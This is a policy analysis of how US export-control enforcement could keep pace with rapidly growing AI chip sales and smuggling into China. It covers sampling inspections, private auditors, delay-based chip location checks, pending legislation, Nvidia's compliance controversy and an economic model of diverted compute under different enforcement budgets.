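A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of plutonium, however much other countries have. Eight kilograms taken in 1990 could still be enough for a bomb today. If a constant percentage of a growing supply goes missing, the number of bombs that could be made from the missing plutonium also grows.

There is no such fixed amount for useful compute. The number of chips a company needs to train a competitive model depends on what its rivals are using, and the chips lose much of their value for this purpose within about four years. Premise 4, that the absolute amount is what matters, therefore needs separate evidence for compute, whereas it is nearly true by definition for plutonium.

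Some individual tasks do require a minimum amount of computing power. An aircraft designer with enough for a particular simulation can keep running it even if other countries build much faster machines. Goodman and colleagues found that the minimum for a given task tends to fall over time as software improves. If the government wants to prevent one such task, a constant leakage share will eventually let through enough compute to do it, and better software will make that happen sooner. The same share may be tolerable for much longer if the goal is to preserve an American lead in the most demanding tasks, because those tasks keep changing as the fastest computers improve.

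## Enforcement whose cost need not rise with every chip

An agency that tried to inspect every AI chip would have to grow as fast as chip sales. The cost of other measures rises only with the number of shipments or data centers, and a few cost about the same however many chips they cover. These differences largely determine which measures could keep up with a market whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

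### What drives the cost of each measure

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chip performance keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, enforcement work that depends on the number of chips grows about 60% a year. Work that depends on the number of shipments, buyers or data centers grows more slowly if orders and sites get larger. Fixed investments, such as software, hardly grow.

| Measure | What drives the cost | Who pays | Main weakness |
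|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every chip | Chips | BIS or the data center | Too slow for large sites |
| Checking export documents | Shipments | Exporters | Documents may be false |
| Inspecting a random sample | Data centers | BIS, or importers who hire auditors | Inspectors need access and a reliable list of chips |
| Checking customers before a sale | Buyers | Sellers | Doesn't cover what happens afterward |
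| Checking location by reply time | Mostly fixed | Chip designers | Doesn't cover chips that aren't installed yet |
| Rewarding whistleblowers | Tips | Violators, through their fines | Offers little when BIS can't collect a fine |
| Better data tools for BIS | Mostly fixed | Taxpayers | Produces more leads than agents can follow |
| Making sellers liable for diversion | Buyers | Sellers | Hard to apply after several resales |

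A fee on exports belongs in a separate category, because it detects nothing itself but could pay for the other measures.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of these measures would work for AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten measures that BIS could introduce within about a year, based on the researchers' judgment rather than tests. It rates on-site inspections and delay-based location checks as highly effective, customer checks as moderately effective, and document checks as weak on their own.

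### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to count everything in a data center to find out whether a substantial share of its chips is missing. If a share q is missing, a chip chosen at random has a probability of 1 − q of being there. The chance that all n chips in a sample are there is about (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check a random sample of n chips, where n is about 3/q and q is the share missing. If 1% of the chips are missing, they need to check about 300. For a gap as large as the 37% in Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed, a sample of seven would have been enough.

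The sample-size formula doesn't include the size of the site, which matters slightly at small sites because each chip checked is a noticeable share of the total. But to detect a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors need a larger sample at a larger site, because that number is a smaller share of the total.

| Chips at the site | Sample needed if 1% are missing | Sample needed if 100 chips are missing |
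|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 29,500 |

The middle column shows that a site can grow a thousandfold without needing a noticeably larger sample, which helps enforcement. The right-hand column shows the same problem as the plutonium accounts.

Inspectors also have to sample by server rather than by chip, because whole servers tend to go missing together. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would reveal much more than checking all eight chips in each of 38, even though the number of chips checked is about the same.

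A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation, such as repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, if each replaced chip was away for a month, a sample of 300 would have about an 11% chance of including a missing chip. One missing chip therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it is a reason to ask for repair records.

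BIS could also have owners send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an American embassy or consulate. A site with 100,000 chips already replaces about 450 a year, so sending in 300 would be a modest addition. BIS would need a central register of who owns each chip, which doesn't exist, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

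Such a register would let BIS measure the leakage share directly. If 3% of chips were missing, BIS could estimate the share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, by checking a random sample of about 1,100 chips from the whole register. That would be a much narrower range than Epoch AI's current 1.5% to 8%. Owners who refused to cooperate would complicate the estimate, but the number of refusals would also be useful to know.

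### Private auditors

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes that importers of AI chips hire private auditors to carry out the inspections instead of BIS. BIS would accredit and supervise the auditors. It could make hiring an auditor a condition of a license, or exempt importers who hire one from needing a license.

The proposal estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Inspectors would visit sites with more chips more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, which is 0.005% of the chips' purchase price and roughly $3,000 per inspection.

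If owners other than the five largest held 29% of Nvidia's 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips, auditors would have to monitor about 2 million chips. They would carry out about 1,700 inspections a year for about $5 million. For comparison, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 across all controlled products.

The number of inspections needed depends heavily on how many sites house the chips. If visits are random, a site must average three every six months to have a 95% chance of at least one in that period. At that rate, seventy inspections a month would cover about 140 sites, with an average of 7,000 chips each. Ten times as many sites would need ten times as many visits, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Inspecting small sites less often would reduce the number of visits, but the shell companies that CNAS describes may well have only a few hundred chips each.

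Because the importer pays the auditor, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the customer to a more forgiving competitor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this conflict of interest with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

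BIS could adopt the same arrangement by collecting a standard charge from importers and choosing the auditor itself. It would also need people to repeat some inspections. The proposal estimates that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the program, compared with the 299 in its enforcement unit. Auditors would still need foreign governments and companies to let them in, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors during a visit.

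### Checking location by the speed of a reply

A chip can also help to confirm its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. Delay-based location verification works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
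5. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away.

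A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a busy network. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, explain that the server's software, network equipment and internet routing all add unpredictable delays. The checker has to allow for these delays or it will reject chips that are where they are declared to be, and each extra millisecond allowed makes the result about 100 km less precise. That matters little in Singapore but a great deal in Taiwan, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point.

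Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a radio into the chip's package, so the signal avoids most of those delays. In simulations, the round-trip times of honest chips varied by about 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to 260 km. Nobody has built such a chip yet, and the design wouldn't help with the millions of chips already sold.

The simpler version needs no new hardware. According to Avellar and Grunewald, engineers have already built a rough prototype for the H100. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. If Nvidia sells about 4 million AI chips a year, the servers would cost at most about $3 per chip sold, and less as sales grew.

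The method's biggest weakness is that it can't check chips before they are installed. A chip in a warehouse or on a plane has no power or network connection, so it can't reply. Rapid growth makes this weakness worse because more of the stock is new, and new chips take months to install.

A deadline for chips to respond would help. If exporters registered every serial number, BIS could ask about any chip that hadn't responded within six months of shipment. By then, a diverted chip might already be in China, but BIS would know which buyer to investigate and which seller had supplied the chip.

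More ambitious hardware would take longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that some are much closer to ready than others. Cloud companies already keep billing records that could show who uses how much compute, whereas a tamper-resistant meter on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take another four years to become widespread.

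Market growth would speed up that last stage. If compute sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the previous two years will make up about 84% of all the compute ever sold. A feature added to every new chip could cover most of the world's AI compute within two years, even if older chips were left unchanged.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act would make location verification mandatory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, ten months after its introduction. Companies could comply through inspections of their facilities, written attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law's cost and effectiveness would depend greatly on which of these methods the Commerce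 Department accepted.

In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a set of chip measures for that bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his approval was the last needed to attach three export-control bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet published the final text, so it is uncertain whether the Chip Security Act is one of the other two.

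Nvidia has confirmed that it already has software that can indicate which country its chips are in. It announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips. But Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

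On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is less than 1.5% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and Nvidia has shipped many more since.

Requiring neoclouds to use the tool should increase coverage where it is particularly useful, since CNAS considers front cloud companies one of the two most likely smuggling routes. The requirement would do less to stop shell companies that buy from resellers. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that customers install and control this kind of software, so it provides weaker evidence than a reply that the chip signs and an independent server times.

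### What sellers have to know

Sellers are well placed to prevent diversion because they deal with the buyer before the chips ship. BIS expects them to "know their customer", including by looking for warning signs such as an order too large for the buyer's business. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for risky sales, covering the buyer's owners, directors and planned data center. Commercial software can automate much of this checking by searching company registries and sanctions lists, but it may miss a well-disguised front company.

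Near the top of the supply chain, there are few enough companies for BIS to supervise. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell to a much larger and more scattered group of resellers. BIS could cover many chips by auditing how those distributors choose their customers, but it would learn less about what the resellers do with the chips.

Under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for diversion by a later reseller only if they have "knowledge" of it. That standard covers deliberate ignorance, but BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it actually knew about a violation (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*).

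Holding sellers liable for diversion, even without proof that they knew of it, would give them a strong reason to pay for better checks. Suppose that 3% of a server builder's sales are diverted, and that BIS discovers a quarter of those sales and imposes the maximum fine of twice their value. The expected fines would equal 1.5% of the company's total sales, or 300 times the estimated cost of private audits. The company would also have reason to find the cheapest method of checking, which BIS might not know.

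Strict liability could be unfair to a careful seller whose customer resells to a smuggler. Sellers might also protect themselves by refusing all small buyers in Malaysia, most of whom are presumably honest. BIS could limit both problems by excusing sellers who used an accredited auditor or location checks.

The dispute over what Nvidia knew became public on November 17, when fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of smuggling. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that they also asked whether the company had "deliberately blinded itself". An unnamed source in the article said Nvidia wasn't the target of any existing national security investigation.

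Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls the same day. The company later added a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that this was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

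House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not publicly acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

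Huang testified that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. He also said that Nvidia learned after 2024 that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at its data centers. An independent auditor would have to report that kind of warning sign to BIS. Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia's chips even after Nvidia stopped selling to it, so one seller's refusal is not enough if chips remain available elsewhere.

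The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. The hearings are evidence of political pressure for stricter supervision, but they don't establish that Nvidia broke the law.

### Rewards, fees and better data

Smuggling thousands of servers requires help from many people, and any of them could report it. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fine, along with confidentiality and protection from retaliation. For the $120 million order described earlier, the maximum fine would be $240 million, and the reward would be between $24 million and $72 million. The reward would grow with the value of the deal, so the incentive to report a large scheme would keep up with the market.

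The model is the whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The program has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion, which implies that they contributed to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. In one case, three people shared $83 million for information about the brokerage Merrill Lynch. According to Grunewald, research suggests that the program reduced accounting fraud and insider trading, but few studies have examined its effect on lawbreaking.

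Rewards will probably work less well against a small reseller in Malaysia with few assets, because a whistleblower who is owed a share of the fine gets nothing if it goes uncollected. BIS could solve this by paying a fixed minimum from a fund. It would also have to investigate tips quickly, since few people will risk their careers for a reward that may take ten years to arrive.

A fee tied to the value of exports could pay for more investigators. In the third quarter of 2025, companies were spending roughly $200 billion a year on AI chips. If 28% of that was for use outside the United States, a fee of about 0.5% would raise the $301 million that BIS wants for enforcement in 2027. Revenue would rise with spending on chips, so it would probably grow about as fast as the number of chips, without Congress having to vote on it every year.

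Such a fee faces legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exports because it depended on the cargo's value rather than on use of the port. The Export Control Reform Act also bars BIS from charging for license applications. Paying private auditors directly for each inspection might avoid these problems.

The government already takes 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. At $25,000 each, the roughly 40,000 chips that had arrived by November would have earned it about $250 million. That is twice the enforcement unit's 2026 budget, but tying the budget to these sales would give BIS a reason to approve them.

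Better data tools could make existing staff more productive. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* found that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. It estimated that an extra $25 million a year for five years could make them 5 to 10 times as productive. If their workload grows with the number of chips, that gain would offset 3.4 to 4.9 years of growth.

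More productive analysts would find more suspicious companies for agents to investigate, so CSIS also recommended 48 more enforcement positions at $18.4 million a year. BIS's tools still seem to need work. In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks complained about the agency's "antiquated" technology, according to his office's *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). He pointed out that BIS did not learn that Huawei had obtained millions of chip components from TSMC until a private firm took apart one of Huawei's chips. That kind of analysis costs about the same whether Huawei has a thousand such chips or a million.

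### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software are strong evidence that location checks are possible, though nobody has shown that they work reliably on millions of chips.

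Cost is also a weak objection to the simplest measures. A $2.50 annual audit and a $3 location check would be trivial expenses for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The staff time needed to keep inventories, host inspectors and answer questions would cost more, and would burden small data centers most.

Security is a more serious concern, because any new way to communicate with a chip gives hackers something else to attack. Nvidia's security chief argued in August 2025 that chips should have neither backdoors nor remote "kill switches". A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a random number, without revealing what it is computing or accepting an order to stop.

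The objection applies more strongly to the radio design by Rajaraman and colleagues, in which a chip stops working if it doesn't keep passing location checks. The design's timing limit would reject about one in 1,000 replies from chips in permitted locations. If a million such chips replied once a day, about 1,000 would fail every day. The design would let a chip resume work as soon as it passed again, and would flag it as suspicious only after nine failures in 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, about one in a million of these chips would be wrongly flagged over 1,000 checks. But a network outage could make thousands fail together, which is a strong argument against shutting chips down automatically.

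Customers may also distrust hardware that reports its location to an American company. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, and governments friendly to the United States may have similar worries about sensitive data centers. For now, few customers could switch to comparable Chinese chips. Nvidia could reduce their concerns by publishing the software for outside experts to examine and letting local organizations run the landmark servers. Ansari argues that verification hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear seals do, rather than make it impossible. This approach would also reduce the need for a remote shutdown.

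### Which measures can keep pace

The table shows how the work involved in several measures would change by 2028 if chip sales grow to about four times their 2025 level in units and 16 times in compute.

| Measure | Work in 2028 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting every chip | About 4 times |
| Sampling to find a fixed missing share at each site | Unchanged if sites grow in size, about 4 times if they grow in number |
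| Sampling to find a fixed amount of missing compute at each site | About 16 times as many chips per sample, if sites grow in size |
| Timing chips' replies | Nearly unchanged, apart from extra server capacity |
| Checking customers | Grows with the number of buyers |

Location checks and sampling at large sites can keep pace with 2.5-fold growth. For a few years, sampling can also meet the harder goal of limiting the absolute amount of smuggling, because a sample that starts at 300 chips would reach only about 4,700 by 2028. Private audits can grow with the market too, since importers would pay for them. Data tools offer a large one-time gain, and whistleblower rewards grow with the size of the deals exposed. Document checks and customer checks could keep up if software does most of the checking, but they are easier to cheat.

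Finding a gap costs much less than investigating it. If location checks produced one alert for every 10,000 chips, 4 million chips would generate 400 alerts and 16 million would generate 1,600. BIS agents couldn't open a full investigation into every alert on top of their present caseloads.

BIS could avoid much of that work by making the first penalty automatic. A company that couldn't account for its chips would get no more from any seller until it could, and agents would investigate only the largest gaps. This penalty becomes more severe as the market grows faster. If the market grows 2.5-fold in a year, a cloud company that can't buy chips that year ends up with 40% of the compute it would have had by keeping pace. A shell company created for a single order would have much less to lose, so sellers would still need to identify shell companies before shipping.

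## A model of diverted compute under different enforcement budgets

Enforcement capacity, smugglers' prices and Chinese demand all affect how much compute is diverted. A simple model can combine them to estimate how diversion would change with the enforcement budget. Its results are illustrative, because nobody has measured several of its inputs.

The simulations by CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimate how many chips smugglers had already moved, so they don't show how smugglers would respond to more enforcement. The closest published model is in Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), a report for the research organization RAND. In that model, actors compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and stopping them may eventually take more work than a control regime can sustain.

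An early forecast shows how far off such models can be. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that Chinese actors could smuggle 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they attempted large-scale smuggling, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's later median estimate for that year was 280,000, about 50 times the central forecast and above the top of the interval.

### Three formulas

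The model starts with the loss probability from the earlier discussion of swamping. Writing c for enforcement capacity per smuggling channel (kE/N), it is

p = 1 − exp(−c).

That probability determines the markup at which smuggling breaks even:

M = (1 + pf)/(1 − p).

The markup then determines how much diverted compute Chinese companies buy in year t:

Q = A · Gᵗ · M^(−ε).

A is the amount buyers would want from smugglers in the starting year if they could pay the legal price, and G is the factor by which that amount grows each year. The elasticity of demand, ε, is a positive number here, so with ε = 1, doubling the markup halves the amount they buy.

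The model assumes that:

- smugglers compete freely and can get as many chips as buyers want at the break-even markup
- every channel faces the same risk
- smugglers have no costs apart from the chips and the risk of losing them
- each unit of enforcement effort stays equally effective.

The last assumption may be too favorable to BIS, since smugglers can spend money to avoid detection. CNAS estimated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

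### The base case

In the base case, p is 0.2, f is 1 and ε is 1. With f at 1, a smuggler who gets caught loses the chips and pays a penalty equal to their legal price. This penalty is half the maximum civil fine, to allow for fines that BIS reduces or can't collect. The markup is then 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

The value of p is chosen to produce that markup. Known seizures suggest a much lower risk, so the base case probably overstates how much current enforcement achieves.

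| Capacity per channel | Loss probability | Markup | Diverted compute compared with the base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% more |
| Half | 0.106 | 1.24 | 21% more |
| Base case | 0.2 | 1.5 | – |
| 3.1 times | 0.5 | 3 | 50% less |
| 9.3 times | 0.875 | 15 | 90% less |

If the number of channels doubles while BIS's capacity stays flat, each channel faces half as much enforcement, the markup falls from 1.5 to 1.24, and diversion rises by 21%. If BIS stopped enforcing the controls, diversion would rise by 50% but no further, because smugglers who pay the legal price for chips won't sell them for less.

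Swamping can therefore add at most 50% to diversion in the base case, and only once. If demand doubles every year, demand growth adds 100% after one year and 300% after two. Even a jump from 20 smuggling channels to 200, as in the earlier example, would add less than one year of demand growth. In this model, what Chinese companies want and can afford limits diversion, however many chips the rest of the world buys.

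Added enforcement can reduce diversion by more than swamping can increase it, but large reductions are expensive. Halving diversion takes about three times the capacity per channel, and cutting it to a tenth takes about nine times.

### How fast Chinese demand is growing

Chinese companies' spending gives a rough idea of G. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, the rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to raise capital spending from $65 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, reports that the Rhodium Group expects 13 listed companies to increase their spending on AI infrastructure by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan, and then to just over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. Both forecasts show much faster growth in 2026 than in 2027.

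Compute per dollar improves by 30–60% a year, so demand for compute grows faster than spending. On Moody's figures, demand would grow 2.8- to 3.4-fold in 2026 but only 1.5- to 1.9-fold in 2027. If spending kept growing at its 2027 rate of 18% a year, compute would grow by an average of 1.8- to 2.2-fold a year from 2025 to 2029. The base case uses G = 2.

The true growth in demand for smuggled chips could be lower, because these budgets also pay for Chinese chips. ByteDance raised its planned 2026 spending by at least 25% and gave domestic chips a larger share, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). But those suppliers can't produce enough to meet demand,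 so some buyers may turn to smugglers.

Government projects are unlikely to add much demand for smuggled chips. Trivium China (2026) describes a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, reportedly using at least 80% domestic chips. That would leave at most $12 billion a year for data centers that use foreign chips, including their buildings and power.

Money may become the tighter limit. Stan reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows, and quotes a Rhodium partner who says financing constraints will be "probably more decisive" in the long run. Moody's, however, thinks large companies on both sides of the Pacific have enough cash to absorb 12 to 24 months of elevated spending without much damage to their credit.

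A constant leakage share would eventually strain these budgets. With world supply growing 2.5-fold a year, it would mean about 18.8 million H100e smuggled in 2029. At the 2025 gray-market price of $23,000 per H100e, falling as compute per dollar improves, that would cost:

- about $150 billion if compute per dollar improves 30% a year
- about $66 billion if it improves 60% a year.

ByteDance's first plan for 2026 allocated half of its capital spending to AI chips, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025). If the companies in the Moody's forecast did the same, and their spending kept growing 18% a year, they would spend about $115 billion on chips in 2029. The cost of smuggled chips would be more than half of that at the lower estimate and would exceed it at the higher one. In 2025, it would have been about a third of their chip spending.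 Other Chinese buyers would add some money, but they would have to add a lot to bring these shares down much.

World supply can outgrow Chinese budgets because American companies pay for most of it. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025. When a company like Microsoft buys more chips, world supply rises, but Chinese companies have no more money to spend on smuggled ones.

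### Four enforcement budgets

The table compares four policies that begin in 2027. Demand doubles every year, and the numbers of chips and smuggling channels both grow 60% a year. The model starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025. Capacity per channel stays at its base level in 2026, which is slightly generous because the enforcement budget grew by about 40%.

| Million H100e diverted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
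|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat budget | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| One increase of 2.5 times in 2027 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Budget that grows 60% a year | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Verification that holds p at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

With no enforcement from 2027, diverted compute in 2029 would be 11.5 million H100e. A flat enforcement budget gives a result close to that, because growth in the number of channels reduces the loss probability to about 5%.

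The single increase is about the size of BIS's 2027 request. In its first year, it works better than steady growth, but the number of channels catches up with it in about two years. From 2027 to 2029, it prevents the diversion of about 3.1 million H100e compared with a flat budget, or 18% of the total.

Verification halves the amount that buyers want, which offsets one doubling of demand and keeps diversion in 2027 at the 2026 level. Diversion then doubles every year again. By 2029, it is half of what it would be if the budget had grown with the market, but still eight times the 2025 estimate.

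Ordinary investigations could also hold p at 0.5, but BIS would need about 13 times its 2026 capacity by 2029. Sytsma recommends enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, and the location checks and sampling described earlier come closer to this. Avellar and Grunewald accept that smugglers could evade any one of their proposed measures, but argue that the costs of evasion compound when BIS combines them. Two independent checks that each catch 30% of consignments would together catch 51%. Three that each catch half would catch 87.5%, the rate needed for a tenfold cut. But a well-disguised front company might pass all three for the same reason, which would make the combined rate much lower.

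Reaching p = 0.5 also requires penalties that cause smugglers a loss. If a location check finds a server missing after the smuggler has been paid, that counts as a loss in this model only if BIS can collect a fine or cut off a business the smuggler wanted to keep.

### When the leakage share rises or falls

If world supply grows by a factor of g each year, the leakage share changes from one year to the next by a factor of

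(G/g) · (Mₜ/Mₜ₊₁)^ε.

The share rises if this is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is below 1. If enforcement keeps pace with the number of channels, the markup doesn't change and only G and g matter. The share then stays constant only if Chinese demand grows exactly as fast as world supply.

At G = 2 and g = 2.5, the share falls 20% a year with steady enforcement. It would stay constant only if the markup fell 20% a year, from 1.5 to 1.2 and then to 0.96 after two years, when smugglers would be selling chips for less than they paid.

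A sudden collapse in enforcement could raise the share, but only briefly. The markup would have to fall below 1.2 within a year, which would happen if the number of channels grew by a factor of more than 2.3 while BIS's capacity stayed flat. After that, even abolishing enforcement would raise diversion by less than 20% on top of the growth in demand, which is too little to keep up with world supply for another year.

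Under all four policies in the table, the share falls from about 3.6% in 2025. By 2029, it is:

- 2.0% with a flat budget
- 1.7% with one large increase
- 1.5% with a budget that grows with the market
- 0.7% with verification.

A falling leakage share therefore doesn't show that enforcement is working. With a flat budget, BIS could report that the share had nearly halved, even though diversion had grown more than twentyfold and the risk to each smuggler had dropped by about three-quarters.

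Chinese spending may not grow this steadily. On the Moody's figures, Chinese demand for compute grew faster than 2.5-fold in 2026, so with constant enforcement the share would have risen that year and would then fall in 2027. The share could easily stay roughly constant for a few years even if smuggling had no stable relationship to world supply.

Holding the amount of diverted compute steady is much harder than holding the share steady. The markup would have to double every year, from 1.5 in 2026 to 12 in 2029. By 2029, capacity per channel would need to reach 8.4 times its 2026 level, and total capacity 34 times if the number of channels grew 60% a year. Capacity per channel would have to triple in the first year, when demand doubled, but could then grow more slowly than demand. Eventually, each doubling of demand would require adding about the same amount of capacity per channel, because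 the revenue from each consignment that gets through has to cover the cost of a rapidly growing number that don't.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows diversion in 2029 when one value is changed at a time. Each version starts from the same 2025 estimate. The third column assumes the budget grows as fast as the number of channels, whatever that rate is.

| Million H100e diverted in 2029 | Flat budget | Budget keeps pace | Verification, p = 0.5 |
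|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10.4 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Demand grows 1.5-fold a year | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Demand grows 2.5-fold a year | 25.3 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| ε = 0.5 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| ε = 2 | 14.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Number of channels stays constant | 7.7 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Number of channels grows 2.5-fold a year | 11.2 | 7.7 | 3.8 |

Growth in demand has the largest effect on diversion. Raising G from 1.5 to 2.5 increases diversion almost eightfold under every policy. The growth rate of channels matters much less, because a flat budget already loses most of its effect when channels grow 60% a year.

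Elasticity determines how much enforcement can achieve, and estimates for markets related to smuggled chips differ widely:

- *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes values between 0.2 and 0.7 for demand for AI computing.
- Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find preliminary short-run values just above 1 for the use of language models.
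- *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gets 1.42 from a simulation in which the price of using AI models suddenly halves.

All three concern AI services or computing in general. Demand for smuggled chips should react more strongly to price when buyers can rent chips or buy from Huawei instead.

| Elasticity | Half the capacity per channel | No enforcement | p raised to 0.5 | p needed for a tenfold cut |
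|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% more diversion | 22% more | 29% less | 0.99 |
| 1 | 21% more | 50% more | 50% less | 0.875 |
| 2 | 47% more | 125% more | 75% less | 0.65 |

A higher elasticity increases both the harm from swamping and the benefit of good enforcement. With ε = 2 and a flat budget, the leakage share would rise by about 7% in 2027, then fall again from 2028 because the markup would have less room to drop.

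### Fixed costs of entry

If smugglers' other costs, such as front companies and transport, equal a fraction a of the chips' legal price, the break-even markup becomes

M = (1 + pf + a)/(1 − p).

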